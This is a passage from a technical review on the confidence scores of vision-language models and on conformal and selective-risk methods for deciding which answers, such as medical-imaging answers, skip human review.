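### Testimony or measurement

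All of this work treats a model's stated confidence as a measurement and compares it with how often the model is right. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) calls this a category error. It argues that calibration suits a softmax score, which resembles a measurement, but that "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, like a witness's report. People trust a witness who gives reasons, whose confidence fits those reasons, and who becomes less sure when someone points out that the light was bad. The paper proposes judging VLMs by the same criteria, and also by whether what they report from an image coheres with what they take from text.

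The paper illustrates this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. Some images were noisy or partly covered, and in some items the user challenged the answer, with or without giving a reason. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but under mild degradation its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as it described the evidence getting weaker. The paper grants that measuring calibration would reveal the overconfidence in aggregate, but argues that it would not show that the model's stated confidence was disconnected from its reasons.

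Thirty items can't establish how common this is, but the idea has some appeal. Calibration describes groups of cases, and a doctor with one scan may well learn something from whether the model's reasons support its confidence. A gate that lets some answers skip review, however, needs error rates. Answers stated at 95% must be right often enough to skip review, and answers backed by excellent reasons could still be wrong one time in ten. A hospital can treat "95% sure" as a label, count how often answers with that label are right, and set its threshold accordingly, even if the number isn't a measurement in any deep sense.

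The two standards can also conflict. In Ferdous's study, moderate blur and compression hardly affected accuracy, so a model that stayed 95% sure of a slightly blurred photograph could be perfectly calibrated, though a good witness would presumably have sounded less certain. The calibrated confidence is better for deciding which cases to review, because lowering confidence on images the model still reads correctly would only send more of them to a person.

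## Setting thresholds with statistical guarantees

The fourth view relies on counting errors in a sample of labelled cases, as when a hospital checks how often answers marked "95% sure" are right instead of trusting the number itself. Its supporters argue that a confidence score doesn't have to be a true probability, or even rank answers well, because the sample can bound the error rate of any rule that uses the score. A poor score leads to more deferrals, but the error rate stays within the bound.

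Statistical guarantees are attractive for safety work because their main assumption is about the cases, not the model. A hospital that can't inspect a vendor's network can still collect scans with known answers. It can use them for conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of possible answers, or for selective risk control, which bounds the error rate among the cases that a gate accepts.

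### A cutoff from 999 cases

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. It needs a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which is high when answer $y$ fits image $x$ badly. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for $y$. The example below uses 999 labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on and an error allowance of 10%.

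1. Compute the nonconformity score of the right answer in each of the 999 cases.
2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cutoff $\hat{q}$.
3. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

In general, with $n$ cases and an allowance of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. The set $C(X)$ then satisfies

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

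where $Y$ is the right answer. This probability is the set coverage.

The proof depends on how the new case's score, for its unknown right answer, ranks when added to the other 999. If the 1,000 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set misses the right answer only if the rank is above 900, which happens 10% of the time. Cases drawn at random from the same stream of patients are exchangeable, but cases from before and after a change of scanner may not be.

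Suppose the cutoff is 0.85, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives a head CT probabilities of 0.88 for bleeding and 0.12 for a fracture, the set contains only bleeding. If the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.27, the set contains both. A badly overconfident model would often give the right answer a tiny probability, which would push the cutoff towards 1 and let more answers into every set. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores give valid sets, but large and useless ones.

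The 90% is also an average over possible draws of the labelled cases. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, a single draw of about 1,000 cases typically gives a true set coverage between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, the same formula gives roughly 84% to 96%.

### What a set of several answers means

The natural rule for a gate is to accept a case when its set contains exactly one answer and defer it to a reviewer otherwise. Empty sets are deferred because no answer fits well enough. The reviewer also sees the answers in the set, which may save time if there are only a few.

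However, 90% set coverage doesn't mean that 90% of the accepted answers are right. Suppose 500 of 1,000 scans get one answer and 500 get several. The sets could miss the right answer for 100 scans, all of them scans with a single answer. The gate would then accept 500 answers with a 20% error rate, and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee applies to the whole system's final answers only if a reviewer always picks the right answer when the set contains it.

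### Bounding the errors that get through

Selective risk control applies directly to the accepted cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a version for image classifiers that assumes nothing about the confidence score. Fix a threshold, run the gate on labelled cases, and count $k$ errors among the $m$ cases it accepts. The upper bound $b$ on the true error rate is the solution of

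$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, such as 5%. If there are no errors, this reduces to $(1-b)^m = \delta$. With 300 accepted cases and no errors, $b = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$. If the true error rate were above 1%, a run of 300 correct answers would have had a probability of less than 5%.

| Bound on the error rate | Accepted cases needed, no errors | Accepted cases needed, one error | No errors, best of 100 thresholds |
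|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7,598 |

The last column matters because the threshold is usually chosen from the data. Someone who tries 100 thresholds on the same cases and keeps the most permissive one that passes may have picked one that passed by chance. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), which applies the method to individual claims by VLMs, notes that searching without the correction gives higher coverage but no statistical guarantee.

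With a good score, a gate can meet a strict error guarantee and still accept most inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% on accepted images, with 99.9% confidence, and their gate accepted 78% of the images.

Ruling out rare, serious errors takes many more labelled scans. Bounding the error rate at 0.1% requires about 3,000 accepted cases without an error, so a gate that accepts 40% of scans would need 7,500 labelled scans. Even a gate with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would have only about a one in five chance of accepting 3,000 cases without an error.

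A bound on the overall error rate also gives little protection against a particular type of error. If 1 in 200 accepted chest X-rays shows a collapsed lung, a model that misses every collapse can still satisfy a 1% bound. To show that the model misses fewer than 1% of these cases, a hospital would need about 300 accepted X-rays with a collapsed lung and no misses. It would have to label about 60,000 accepted X-rays to find that many, unless it can find the positive cases another way.

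### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which. The system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for "not listed here", and reads the probability the model assigns to each option's letter label. KnowNo keeps the options whose probability meets the conformal cutoff. The robot acts if only one remains and otherwise asks a person to choose.

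KnowNo sets its cutoff with 400 labelled scenarios, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label. In a task with several steps, what the robot does at one step changes what it sees at the next, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo therefore treats the whole task as one case and scores it by the lowest probability the model assigns to the correct action at any step.

A real robot arm sorted toy food in 50 trials, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it asked at least once in 92% of trials. In simulation, the robot needed more help to reach the same success rate when it used a simpler rule that added up uncorrected probabilities. With GPT-3.5 as the replacement model, which was biased towards the letters D and E, planning success still met the 85% target, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%, as expected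 under the fourth view when the score is bad.

The guarantee covers only the plan, not its execution. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Ren and colleagues explicitly assume that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out its plans, and that the person helps faithfully. The first assumption fails when a VLM misreads the scene.

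Later papers build on KnowNo. *Introspective Planning* (2024) makes the robot ask for help less often when the instruction is clear, and *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to vision-and-language navigation, where an agent follows written directions using what it sees. Developers of robot failure detectors also use conformal methods to set alarm thresholds.

### Answer sets from vision-language models

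On ordinary benchmarks, the guarantee mostly holds for VLMs, as expected from the theorem. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) reports set coverage at or above its 90% target for most models and datasets, with small dips on MMMU-Pro. Larger models produced smaller sets, and mathematics with diagrams led to larger ones.

Free text adds a problem because the set can contain only answers that the model produces. *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (2026) drew 24 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter VLM. On a test about text in photographs, these included an acceptable answer for about 88% of questions, so no cutoff could have produced sets with an acceptable answer for 90%. The target for this test was 80%.

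This limit can be serious for radiology reports. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had a model write ten drafts for each chest X-ray and used conformal methods to select a set that should contain at least one acceptable draft. Radiologists compared the drafts for 97 X-rays with the images and judged 39% of the drafts acceptable. One configuration returned all ten drafts every time, but only 77% of the X-rays had an acceptable draft among them, so a 90% target was again unattainable.

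At a target of 70%, one method returned about five drafts per X-ray and reached 67–68%, while another reached 75–76% by returning nearly all ten drafts. It's hard to see why a radiologist would read five drafts to find an acceptable one instead of writing the report.

Those cutoffs came from an automatic definition of "acceptable" based on CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from report text. Its scores showed no positive association with the radiologists' judgments. The program compares each draft with the original report, and the radiologists found 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable too. Kontogeorgis and colleagues conclude that a conformal guarantee applies to the chosen definition of error, not automatically to clinical safety.

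They also set cutoffs from the radiologists' own judgments, using 77 X-rays at a time. With these cutoffs and a 70% target, the more stable version of the method with smaller sets averaged 8.6 drafts. The other method found a usable cutoff in only 3 to 6 of 100 random splits of the data. These results come from one model and one public dataset, and the annotated X-rays were not a random sample. The failed runs still matter because an average over successful runs leaves them out.

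### What medical gates can certify

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, asked how many medical VQA answers selective risk control would let through without review. They tested nine confidence scores on five general-purpose VLMs and three benchmarks, with a 5% chance that a certificate is wrong. With one threshold for all five models and an error tolerance of 20%, the best score could certify only 11.5% of answers on SLAKE and none on PATH-VQA, which covers pathology. Nothing was certified at an error tolerance of 5%.

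A hospital would normally use one model, and results were better in that setting. For each of the three most accurate models on SLAKE, the best score certified about half of the answers at the 20% tolerance. That tolerance is far too loose for most clinical uses, as the researchers imply by calling their tolerances illustrative.

Certified thresholds led to error rates above 20% on new questions in 1 of 20 combinations of model, score and dataset, compared with 14 of 36 for uncertified thresholds that looked good on the labelled cases. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, which requires no labelled cases, exceeded 20% in 12 of 28.

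Neither calibration nor AUROC predicted which score would certify the most answers. On SLAKE, a probe with an ECE of 0.03 certified 7.6% of answers, and the score with the best AUROC, 0.695, certified 6.0%. The average token log-likelihood certified 11.5% with an AUROC of 0.659. A strict gate accepts only the most confident answers, so the share it certifies depends on how many errors are among them, whereas AUROC averages over the whole ranking.

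Labelled cases can also be used to improve the score, but this leaves fewer for certifying it. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, retraining a probe on half of them raised the share certified across all five models from 6.8% to 37.6%. For one model with 500 labelled questions, the same split cut the certified share from 48.7% to 5.1%. Using the same labels for both purposes avoids the split but requires a method designed for it. In conformal prediction, *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that naive reuse makes the prediction sets smaller but lowers set coverage, whereas its own reuse method came closer to the target set coverage and also improved the sets.

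The number of labelled cases can overstate the evidence. SLAKE's questions share a small number of images, and answers about the same image tend to be right or wrong together. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated each image, rather than each question, as the unit, they could not certify anything on SLAKE for any of the five models using a score trained elsewhere. A hospital with 1,000 questions about 90 scans has much less evidence than 1,000 independent questions would provide, at least for patients it hasn't seen yet.

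### A good average can hide a bad group

The strongest objection to the conformal guarantee is that it applies only on average. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 scans are easy and 200 are hard, perhaps because the hard ones come from a type of imaging on which the model performs poorly. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for 780 of the easy scans and 120 of the hard ones, overall coverage is 90%, but it is 97.5% for patients with easy scans and only 60% for those with hard ones.

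Group-wise conformal prediction sets a separate cutoff for each group. This would raise set coverage on the hard scans to 90% by making their sets larger. The hospital must choose the groups in advance, be able to tell which group a new scan belongs to, and have enough labelled cases in each. The rule of thumb is about 1,000 cases for an accuracy of two percentage points, so ten groups need about 10,000. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that a guarantee for every individual patient is impossible without further assumptions.

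Guaranteeing coverage for each diagnosis is a little harder because the right diagnosis is unknown at prediction time. The class-wise version computes a separate cutoff for each diagnosis from labelled cases of that disease, then tests each candidate diagnosis against its own cutoff. At a 95% target, a disease with fewer than 19 labelled cases has no finite cutoff, so the method must include it in every prediction set.

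In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) set cutoffs on one collection of skin lesion photographs and tested four contrastive VLMs on two others. In one case, a method that adapts the cutoff to similar images had 96.4% set coverage overall but only 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition.

The paper's own method, CALCoDe, uses separate validation images to find diagnoses with low set coverage and gives each of them a more lenient cutoff. It also defers images that differ from those used to set it up. The table shows averages over the four models for a target of 95%, and CALCoDe's figures exclude the cases it deferred (13% on ISIC 2019 and 32% on PAD-UFES-20).

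| Test collection | Method | Set coverage | Set coverage, worst diagnosis | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | Standard conformal | 92.7% | 44.0% | 5.95 of 7 |
| ISIC 2019 | Class-wise | 93.8% | 80.9% | 6.08 of 7 |
| ISIC 2019 | CALCoDe | 98.9% | 97.0% | 6.71 of 7 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Standard conformal | 87.2% | 69.8% | 4.40 of 5 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Class-wise | 94.7% | 75.1% | 4.14 of 5 |
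| PAD-UFES-20 | CALCoDe | 99.9% | 98.9% | 4.99 of 5 |

CALCoDe protects the worst diagnosis almost entirely by including nearly every label in its sets. Random sets averaging 6.71 of the seven labels would contain the right one about 96% of the time. Akhtar and Tanveer write that such near-complete sets are a sign that the model can't tell the diseases apart on the new images, and that no later adjustment of cutoffs can fix this. A gate based on these sets would be safe, since it would send nearly every case to a person, but the hospital would then gain very little from the model.

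### When the cases change

CALCoDe's figures on the new collections are observations, because the theorem requires exchangeable cases and images from another clinic don't qualify. Shift-aware methods try to restore the guarantee by weighting the old cases. Each labelled case gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common such a case is at the new site, and the cutoff comes from the weighted scores. Suppose half of the labelled brain scans are of infants, but infants make up only 5% of the new hospital's patients. Infant scans get a weight of 0.1 and adult scans a weight of 1.9. The price is precision, as 1,000 cases weighted this way are worth only about 550 equally weighted ones.

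This version needs no labels from the new site, but it needs the ratio $w(x)$, and estimating that for whole images is much harder than counting infants. It also assumes that a given image has the same chance of each diagnosis at both sites. If the new site produces images unlike any in the old collection, reweighting the old cases cannot account for them.

A change in how common the diseases are can also break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed this by resampling the same test images with a different mix of diagnoses. If a hospital knows its mix of diagnoses from past records, it can weight the labelled cases to match. For gradual change, it can give recent cases more weight than old ones. If each case counts 1% less than the next newer one, the cutoff is based on the equivalent of at most about 200 cases. The guarantee also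 weakens by an amount that depends on how far the cases have drifted, which nobody knows exactly.

The most dependable remedy is to label new cases. In the same study, resetting the cutoff with 1,000 images from the new source restored set coverage on tissue slides. Labels from the new site also make it possible to detect when the old cutoff has failed. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes kidney-disease models that don't use images. Their set coverage fell to between 22% and 25% on another population, against a target of 90%. Two of the models gave a single answer for nearly every patient there, so a gate that accepted single answers would have let almost all the errors through. The problem could be detected only by using patients with known outcomes, so a hospital that relies on such a gate has to keep checking a random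 sample of the cases it accepts.

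## The sceptical view: confidence fails where the model fails

Applying a threshold to a confidence score adds no information to it. On skin photographs from new clinics, CALCoDe protected the worst-served patients only by including nearly every diagnosis in its prediction sets. Sceptics expect this to be the usual outcome, because a model's confidence score generally comes from the same network as its answer. A dark image or an unfamiliar disease can therefore make both unreliable. When that happens, the threshold works on cases the model would mostly get right anyway and lets through the errors it was supposed to catch.

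### One network, one blind spot

A vision-language model computes a set of internal numbers, $h$, from an image and a question. Its answer depends on $h$, and so do confidence estimates based on token probabilities, agreement among samples or the output of a probe. If the training data contained few small bleeds of a certain kind, a scan with such a bleed may produce almost the same $h$ as a normal scan. The model will then call both scans normal, with almost the same confidence.

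None of the four remedies helps much here. Rescaling gives both scans the same corrected score, a probe that reads $h$ cannot distinguish them, and training that rewards honest doubt has no difference between them to learn from. A threshold with a statistical guarantee limits the average error rate, but it either counts the missed bleeds among the permitted errors or defers the normal scans along with them.

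The argument holds strictly only if the two scans produce identical numbers. Usually some trace of the problem remains, and the dispute is about how much. The argument also doesn't cover checks that use other information, such as the second vision model in TrustVLM or a measurement of how dark the image is.

### Weakest on the hardest images

The main evidence comes from Fazla and colleagues, who tested eight scoring methods on twelve VLMs. They broke down the results of the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by eight image types, with 210 questions each. On MRI, the model answered 69.3% of questions correctly, and its scores were best calibrated and best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Accuracy was 34.2% on endoscopy and 32.3% on histopathology (tissue slides). On both, the ECE was about 0.40, and the AUROC was below 0.60 for every method except the probability of the chosen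 letter, which was close to 0.60.

The other five types fell in between, and ranking all eight by score quality gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Score quality depended more on the type of image than on the scoring method. For every method, the gap between MRI and histopathology was larger than the gap between the best and worst methods on the whole test. GPT-4.1-Mini, the only proprietary model of the twelve, had its best scores on MRI and CT and its worst on endoscopy, where it was also least accurate.

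Low accuracy would make the gate's job harder even if the score stayed equally good. If a share $a$ of all answers is right, then among accepted answers

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{\text{share of right answers accepted}}{\text{share of wrong answers accepted}}$$

For 90% of the accepted MRI answers to be right, the gate has to accept right answers at 4 times the rate of wrong ones. In histopathology, where the scores it uses are worst, the rate for right answers has to be 19 times as high.

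AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, but not for every model and score. Fazla and colleagues computed the correlation between the two across the eight image types for all 96 combinations of model and score, and it was at least 0.5 in 74 of them. It was 0.06 for MedGemma-4B with semantic entropy, and about −0.50 for Molmo-7B with the probability of the chosen letter, which means that this score tended to rank answers better where the model was less accurate. Each correlation rests on only eight points, so the individual values are very uncertain. Accuracy was less consistently linked to ECE, with a correlation of −0.5 or lower in 52 of the 96 combinations.

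### What lucky guesses do to the figures

Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC comes from the multiple-choice format. Suppose every question has four options (the real ones have two to five) and a model knows the answer to 10% of them and guesses the rest at random. It will get 32.5% right, about as many as Qwen2.5-VL-72B on histopathology, but more than two thirds of its right answers will be luck. No confidence score can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Even an ideal score, high when the model knows the answer and low when it guesses, would have an AUROC of 0.65. For a model with the 69.3% accuracy seen on MRI, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.93.

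An AUROC of 0.60 on histopathology is therefore not as bad as it looks. The ideal score in this example would even make a useful gate, because it could accept the 10% of answers that are reliably correct without accepting any errors. Fazla and colleagues report AUROC, ECE and the Brier score, but none of these shows whether the real scores also separate out a group of answers without errors.

The calibration error is harder to excuse. A model that mostly guesses should have low confidence on nearly every slide, and a gate would then send nearly every slide to a pathologist. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, an ECE of 0.40 at 32% accuracy implies an average confidence of roughly 0.7. The researchers' conversion of raw scores may explain some of the error, but probably not most of it, since the same conversion gave much better results on MRI.

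### Taking away the right answer

Fazla and colleagues also tested what happens when the right answer is missing from the options, as might happen when a patient has a disease that nobody listed. They made two versions of each question. The first kept the right answer and added the option "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points, and calibration changed little. The second replaced the right answer with the "none" option, which became the correct choice. Accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 points.

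A score stays calibrated only if its uncertainty rises by about as much as the model's accuracy falls. The table gives five of the twelve models in the second version, with uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy, original → right answer removed | Change in uncertainty, chosen letter | Change in uncertainty, sample consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% → 31.4% | +2.4 | +11.3 |
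| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% → 30.7% | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% → 9.5% | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% → 11.7% | 0.0 | +6.3 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% → 1.6% | −28.3 | −3.5 |

Most uncertainty scores hardly changed. GPT-4.1-Mini lost 12 points of accuracy while its uncertainty rose by less than one point. The ECE went up for every combination of model and score, by as much as 39 points. Sample consistency on Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best, with uncertainty rising by 11 points as accuracy fell by 16, so the ECE grew by only 2.5 points. This is the most accurate model in the study, which gives some hope that better models would pass the test.

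The result makes sense because an answer letter's probability, like a contrastive model's caption score, only measures how well that option fits compared with the others on the list.

However, Molmo-7B picked the "none" option less than 2% of the time, whereas random guessing would pick it 20% to 50% of the time. Some models evidently avoid the option regardless of the image, perhaps because it is seldom the right answer in the exams in their training data. Their loss of accuracy therefore reflects this avoidance as well as a failure to detect that no other option is correct. On Molmo-7B, uncertainty about the chosen letter fell by 24 points when the researchers only added the option, so most of its 28-point fall has little to do with the missing answer.

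### Doubt that predicts fragile answers

The same experiment gave a more encouraging result. Fazla and colleagues found that when the model answered the original question correctly, its uncertainty at that stage partly predicted whether its answer would become wrong after the change.

| Model | AUROC for flips, "none" option added | AUROC for flips, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.80 | 0.65 |
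| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.77 | 0.63 |

These figures use the probability of the chosen letter. Results were more uneven with other models and scores, and when the right answer was removed, 12 of the 96 combinations did about as badly as a baseline with no information, or worse. The researchers describe the signal as evidence about fragility, not yet a usable detector.

A hospital could use this uncertainty signal to evaluate a model before buying it. If the model's correct answers are likely to change when someone adds a line to the question, its benchmark accuracy is less meaningful. The signal is weaker as a warning in daily use. It works best when the right answer remains among the options and worst when it is missing, which is the more dangerous case. High uncertainty also predicts that some wrong answers will become right, so it indicates that an answer is unstable but not whether a change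 would make it right or wrong.

### Noise, heartbeats and galaxies

Outside medicine, the evidence is more mixed. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, tested generative VLMs on ambiguous images and on images that fit none of the given categories. Newer and larger models performed better, but still tended to follow instructions and name a category when they should have declined. An earlier version of the study, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), gives detailed results for six models.

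In one task, the models sorted 3,000 photographs into ten categories such as cats and ships. The prompt allowed the answer "unknown", and 1,200 of the photographs fit none of the categories. Qwen2-7B rejected 76% of these, while the newer Qwen2.5-7B rejected 97% and the 72B version 99%. Very few of the rejections were mistakes. Adding noise to photographs sharply reduced accuracy when the prompt only asked for a category. When the prompt also allowed "unknown", the models rejected more images as the noise grew, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher. The models could detect the noise even though it caused many wrong answers, which is a counterexample to the strict version of the sceptical argument.

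Wang and Nalisnick mixed 1,000 real electrocardiograms (ECGs) with 500 images of random lines. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but the reported precision implies that they also rejected about 76% and 89% of the real ECGs, respectively. Wang and Nalisnick call this over-rejection. But the prompt also allowed "unknown" for tracings the model couldn't classify, so some of these refusals may be the right response from a model that can't read ECGs. Such a model would be safe for a hospital to use but would classify few of its ECGs.

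The galaxy test supports the sceptics. The models sorted 5,000 images of galaxies by shape, and each image came with a record of how much human volunteers had agreed about it. Accuracy dropped on the images that divided the volunteers, and the option to answer "unknown" helped only slightly. The researchers also measured uncertainty by having each model write several captions per image and comparing how much the captions differed. The captions varied more when photographs were noisy, but they were as uniform for ambiguous galaxies as for clear ones. Confidence computed from repeated answers also stayed the same for ambiguous galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick think the models lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise the ambiguity.

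This suggests a narrower and more plausible version of the sceptical view. A capable model can often detect a bad image of a familiar subject. It has much more trouble detecting when it lacks the knowledge to classify an image, because recognising an ambiguous spiral arm takes some of that same knowledge. Histopathology probably resembles the galaxies more than the noisy photographs. Model size also matters, since the 2-billion-parameter models in Ferdous's study couldn't flag even very dark pictures of food.

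A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give more informative confidence scores, however. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared two models small enough for phones and vehicles: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and SmolVLM2, with 500 million parameters. On 2,000 questions about everyday photographs, Qwen was right 55.6% of the time, and its average token probability was about 0.999 on essentially every answer. SmolVLM2 was right less often (47.8%), but its scores varied and its ECE was about half as large (0.228 against 0.443).

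Erol concludes that the larger model's confidence is useless for a gate on this task. Any ordinary threshold would let every answer through, but ten-bin calibration figures can't show whether tiny differences near 0.999 still rank correct answers above wrong ones. On clinical questions, Fazla and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.60 for the uncompressed model with an equivalent score. The two models differ in size, compression and design, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, although it is consistent with Byun and colleagues' finding that AUROC fell as medical VQA models grew. Accuracy seems to predict the quality of a confidence score better across image types within one model than across models.

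### Groups that lose from deferral

A gate can reduce errors overall but increase the error rate for some patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this with ordinary image and text classifiers in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). One of their five datasets contains chest X-rays labelled for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Doctors often drain the fluid through a tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

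To see how deferral can make this worse, define the margin $M$ of an answer as its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A gate with threshold $\tau$ accepts answers with a margin of at least $\tau$ or at most $-\tau$, so the accuracy among accepted answers is

$$\frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. One is centred at 1, for the 90% of patients who have the tube, and the other at −0.5, for the 10% who don't.

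| | Share of patients | Accuracy, no gate | Accuracy, gate at $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 90% | 84% | 96% |
| No tube | 10% | 31% | 18% |
| All patients | 100% | 79% | 90% |

For patients without a tube, most confident answers are wrong, so a stricter threshold removes right answers faster than errors. The hospital might still conclude that the gate works, because it would see overall accuracy rise from 79% to 90%. With bell curves like these, deferral helps any group in which the classifier is right more than half the time and harms any group in which it is right less often. Jones and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for symmetric distributions that meet a condition on their shape.

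Deferral raised overall accuracy on all five real datasets. Accuracy for the worst group fell on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and fluctuated with little gain on three others, including the chest X-rays. On the fifth, a text task, deferring half the cases raised accuracy for the worst group from 65% to 75%, but the gap widened because the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. Training the classifier to perform equally well on all groups largely solved the problem. However, this requires group labels for the training data, and a hospital that buys a finished model doesn't control how it was trained.

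Later work on contrastive VLMs finds the same risk, but less regularly. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (*The Margin Knows the Background*, 2026) tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, on photographs of water birds and land birds, some with mismatched backgrounds. They used a gate meant to accept 80% of images. When the gate used the usual score, the gap between the two highest logits, the acceptance rate for the least-accepted group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Swapping the backgrounds changed this score, so it partly measured whether the bird matched its surroundings. Using the highest logit alone cut the shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

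That fix didn't work on NICO++, a dataset of photographs of 60 categories in six contexts, where the highest logit raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points. Sahoo and colleagues also compared it with a deliberately crude alternative, mixing random numbers into a score. Doing this to any score makes deferral more even across groups but also increases errors. For OpenAI's CLIP on NICO++, the highest logit did no better than random mixing. Neither score was fairer everywhere, so a hospital would have to check coverage and error rates for its own groups.

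Unequal treatment may also be a smaller problem than unsupported inference. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight VLMs with questions about faces in hiring, legal and medical settings, many of which can't be answered from a face. The models' main failure was inferring things such as illness or professional role instead of declining to answer. The weakest model did so on 99% of the unanswerable questions.

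### How far the replies go

Defenders of confidence scores can fairly object that the clinical study is a narrow test. It used multiple-choice questions, eleven of its twelve models have open weights, and clinicians did not confirm that each question could be answered. When outputs had no usable answer, Fazla and colleagues found that models had sometimes refused because of poor images or mismatched options, and these refusals may well have been correct. The best model got only 47% right overall, so the study provides little evidence about confidence scores from a model good enough to use.

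The objection that newer models no longer have this problem has less support. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 318 cases. Each model's average confidence in its leading diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 and hardly varied. Its correlation with the dermatologists' confidence in the same cases was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. When Gemini gave the top rating, it agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time. A case that is hard for doctors may not be hard for a model, but confidence that barely varies can't separate many hard cases from easy ones by either standard. None of the three is among the strongest current models, and the test covers only stated confidence. RadLE 2.0 includes stronger models,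 and some of them were clearly better than others at handing over doubtful cases.

The most serious omission from Fazla and colleagues' tests is trained detectors. They tested only methods that work on a finished model without further training, because clinics usually have to use the vendor's model as supplied. A trained detector can learn from past errors, and the one that Lafon and colleagues built far outperformed CLIP's own score on familiar data. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a good ranking of answers either. On satellite photographs, TrustVLM's example images doubled the model's accuracy, but its ranking was better before that gain. However, Lafon and colleagues' detector lost nearly all its advantage on unfamiliar data, which is what the sceptics worry about. Temperature scaling had a similar limit in MVC-Bench.

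The strongest evidence against a shared blind spot comes from the models' hidden states. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, made 1,404 pairs of physics videos in which one change, such as hiding a key object, makes the outcome impossible to determine. A good model should predict the outcome of one video and decline to do so for the other. The best of sixteen VLMs scored only 0.292 on a measure that requires both. Yet simple probes of the hidden states distinguished answerable videos from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Shifting the hidden states of a single layer in a particular direction made the models decline more or less often, so the information can affect the answer.

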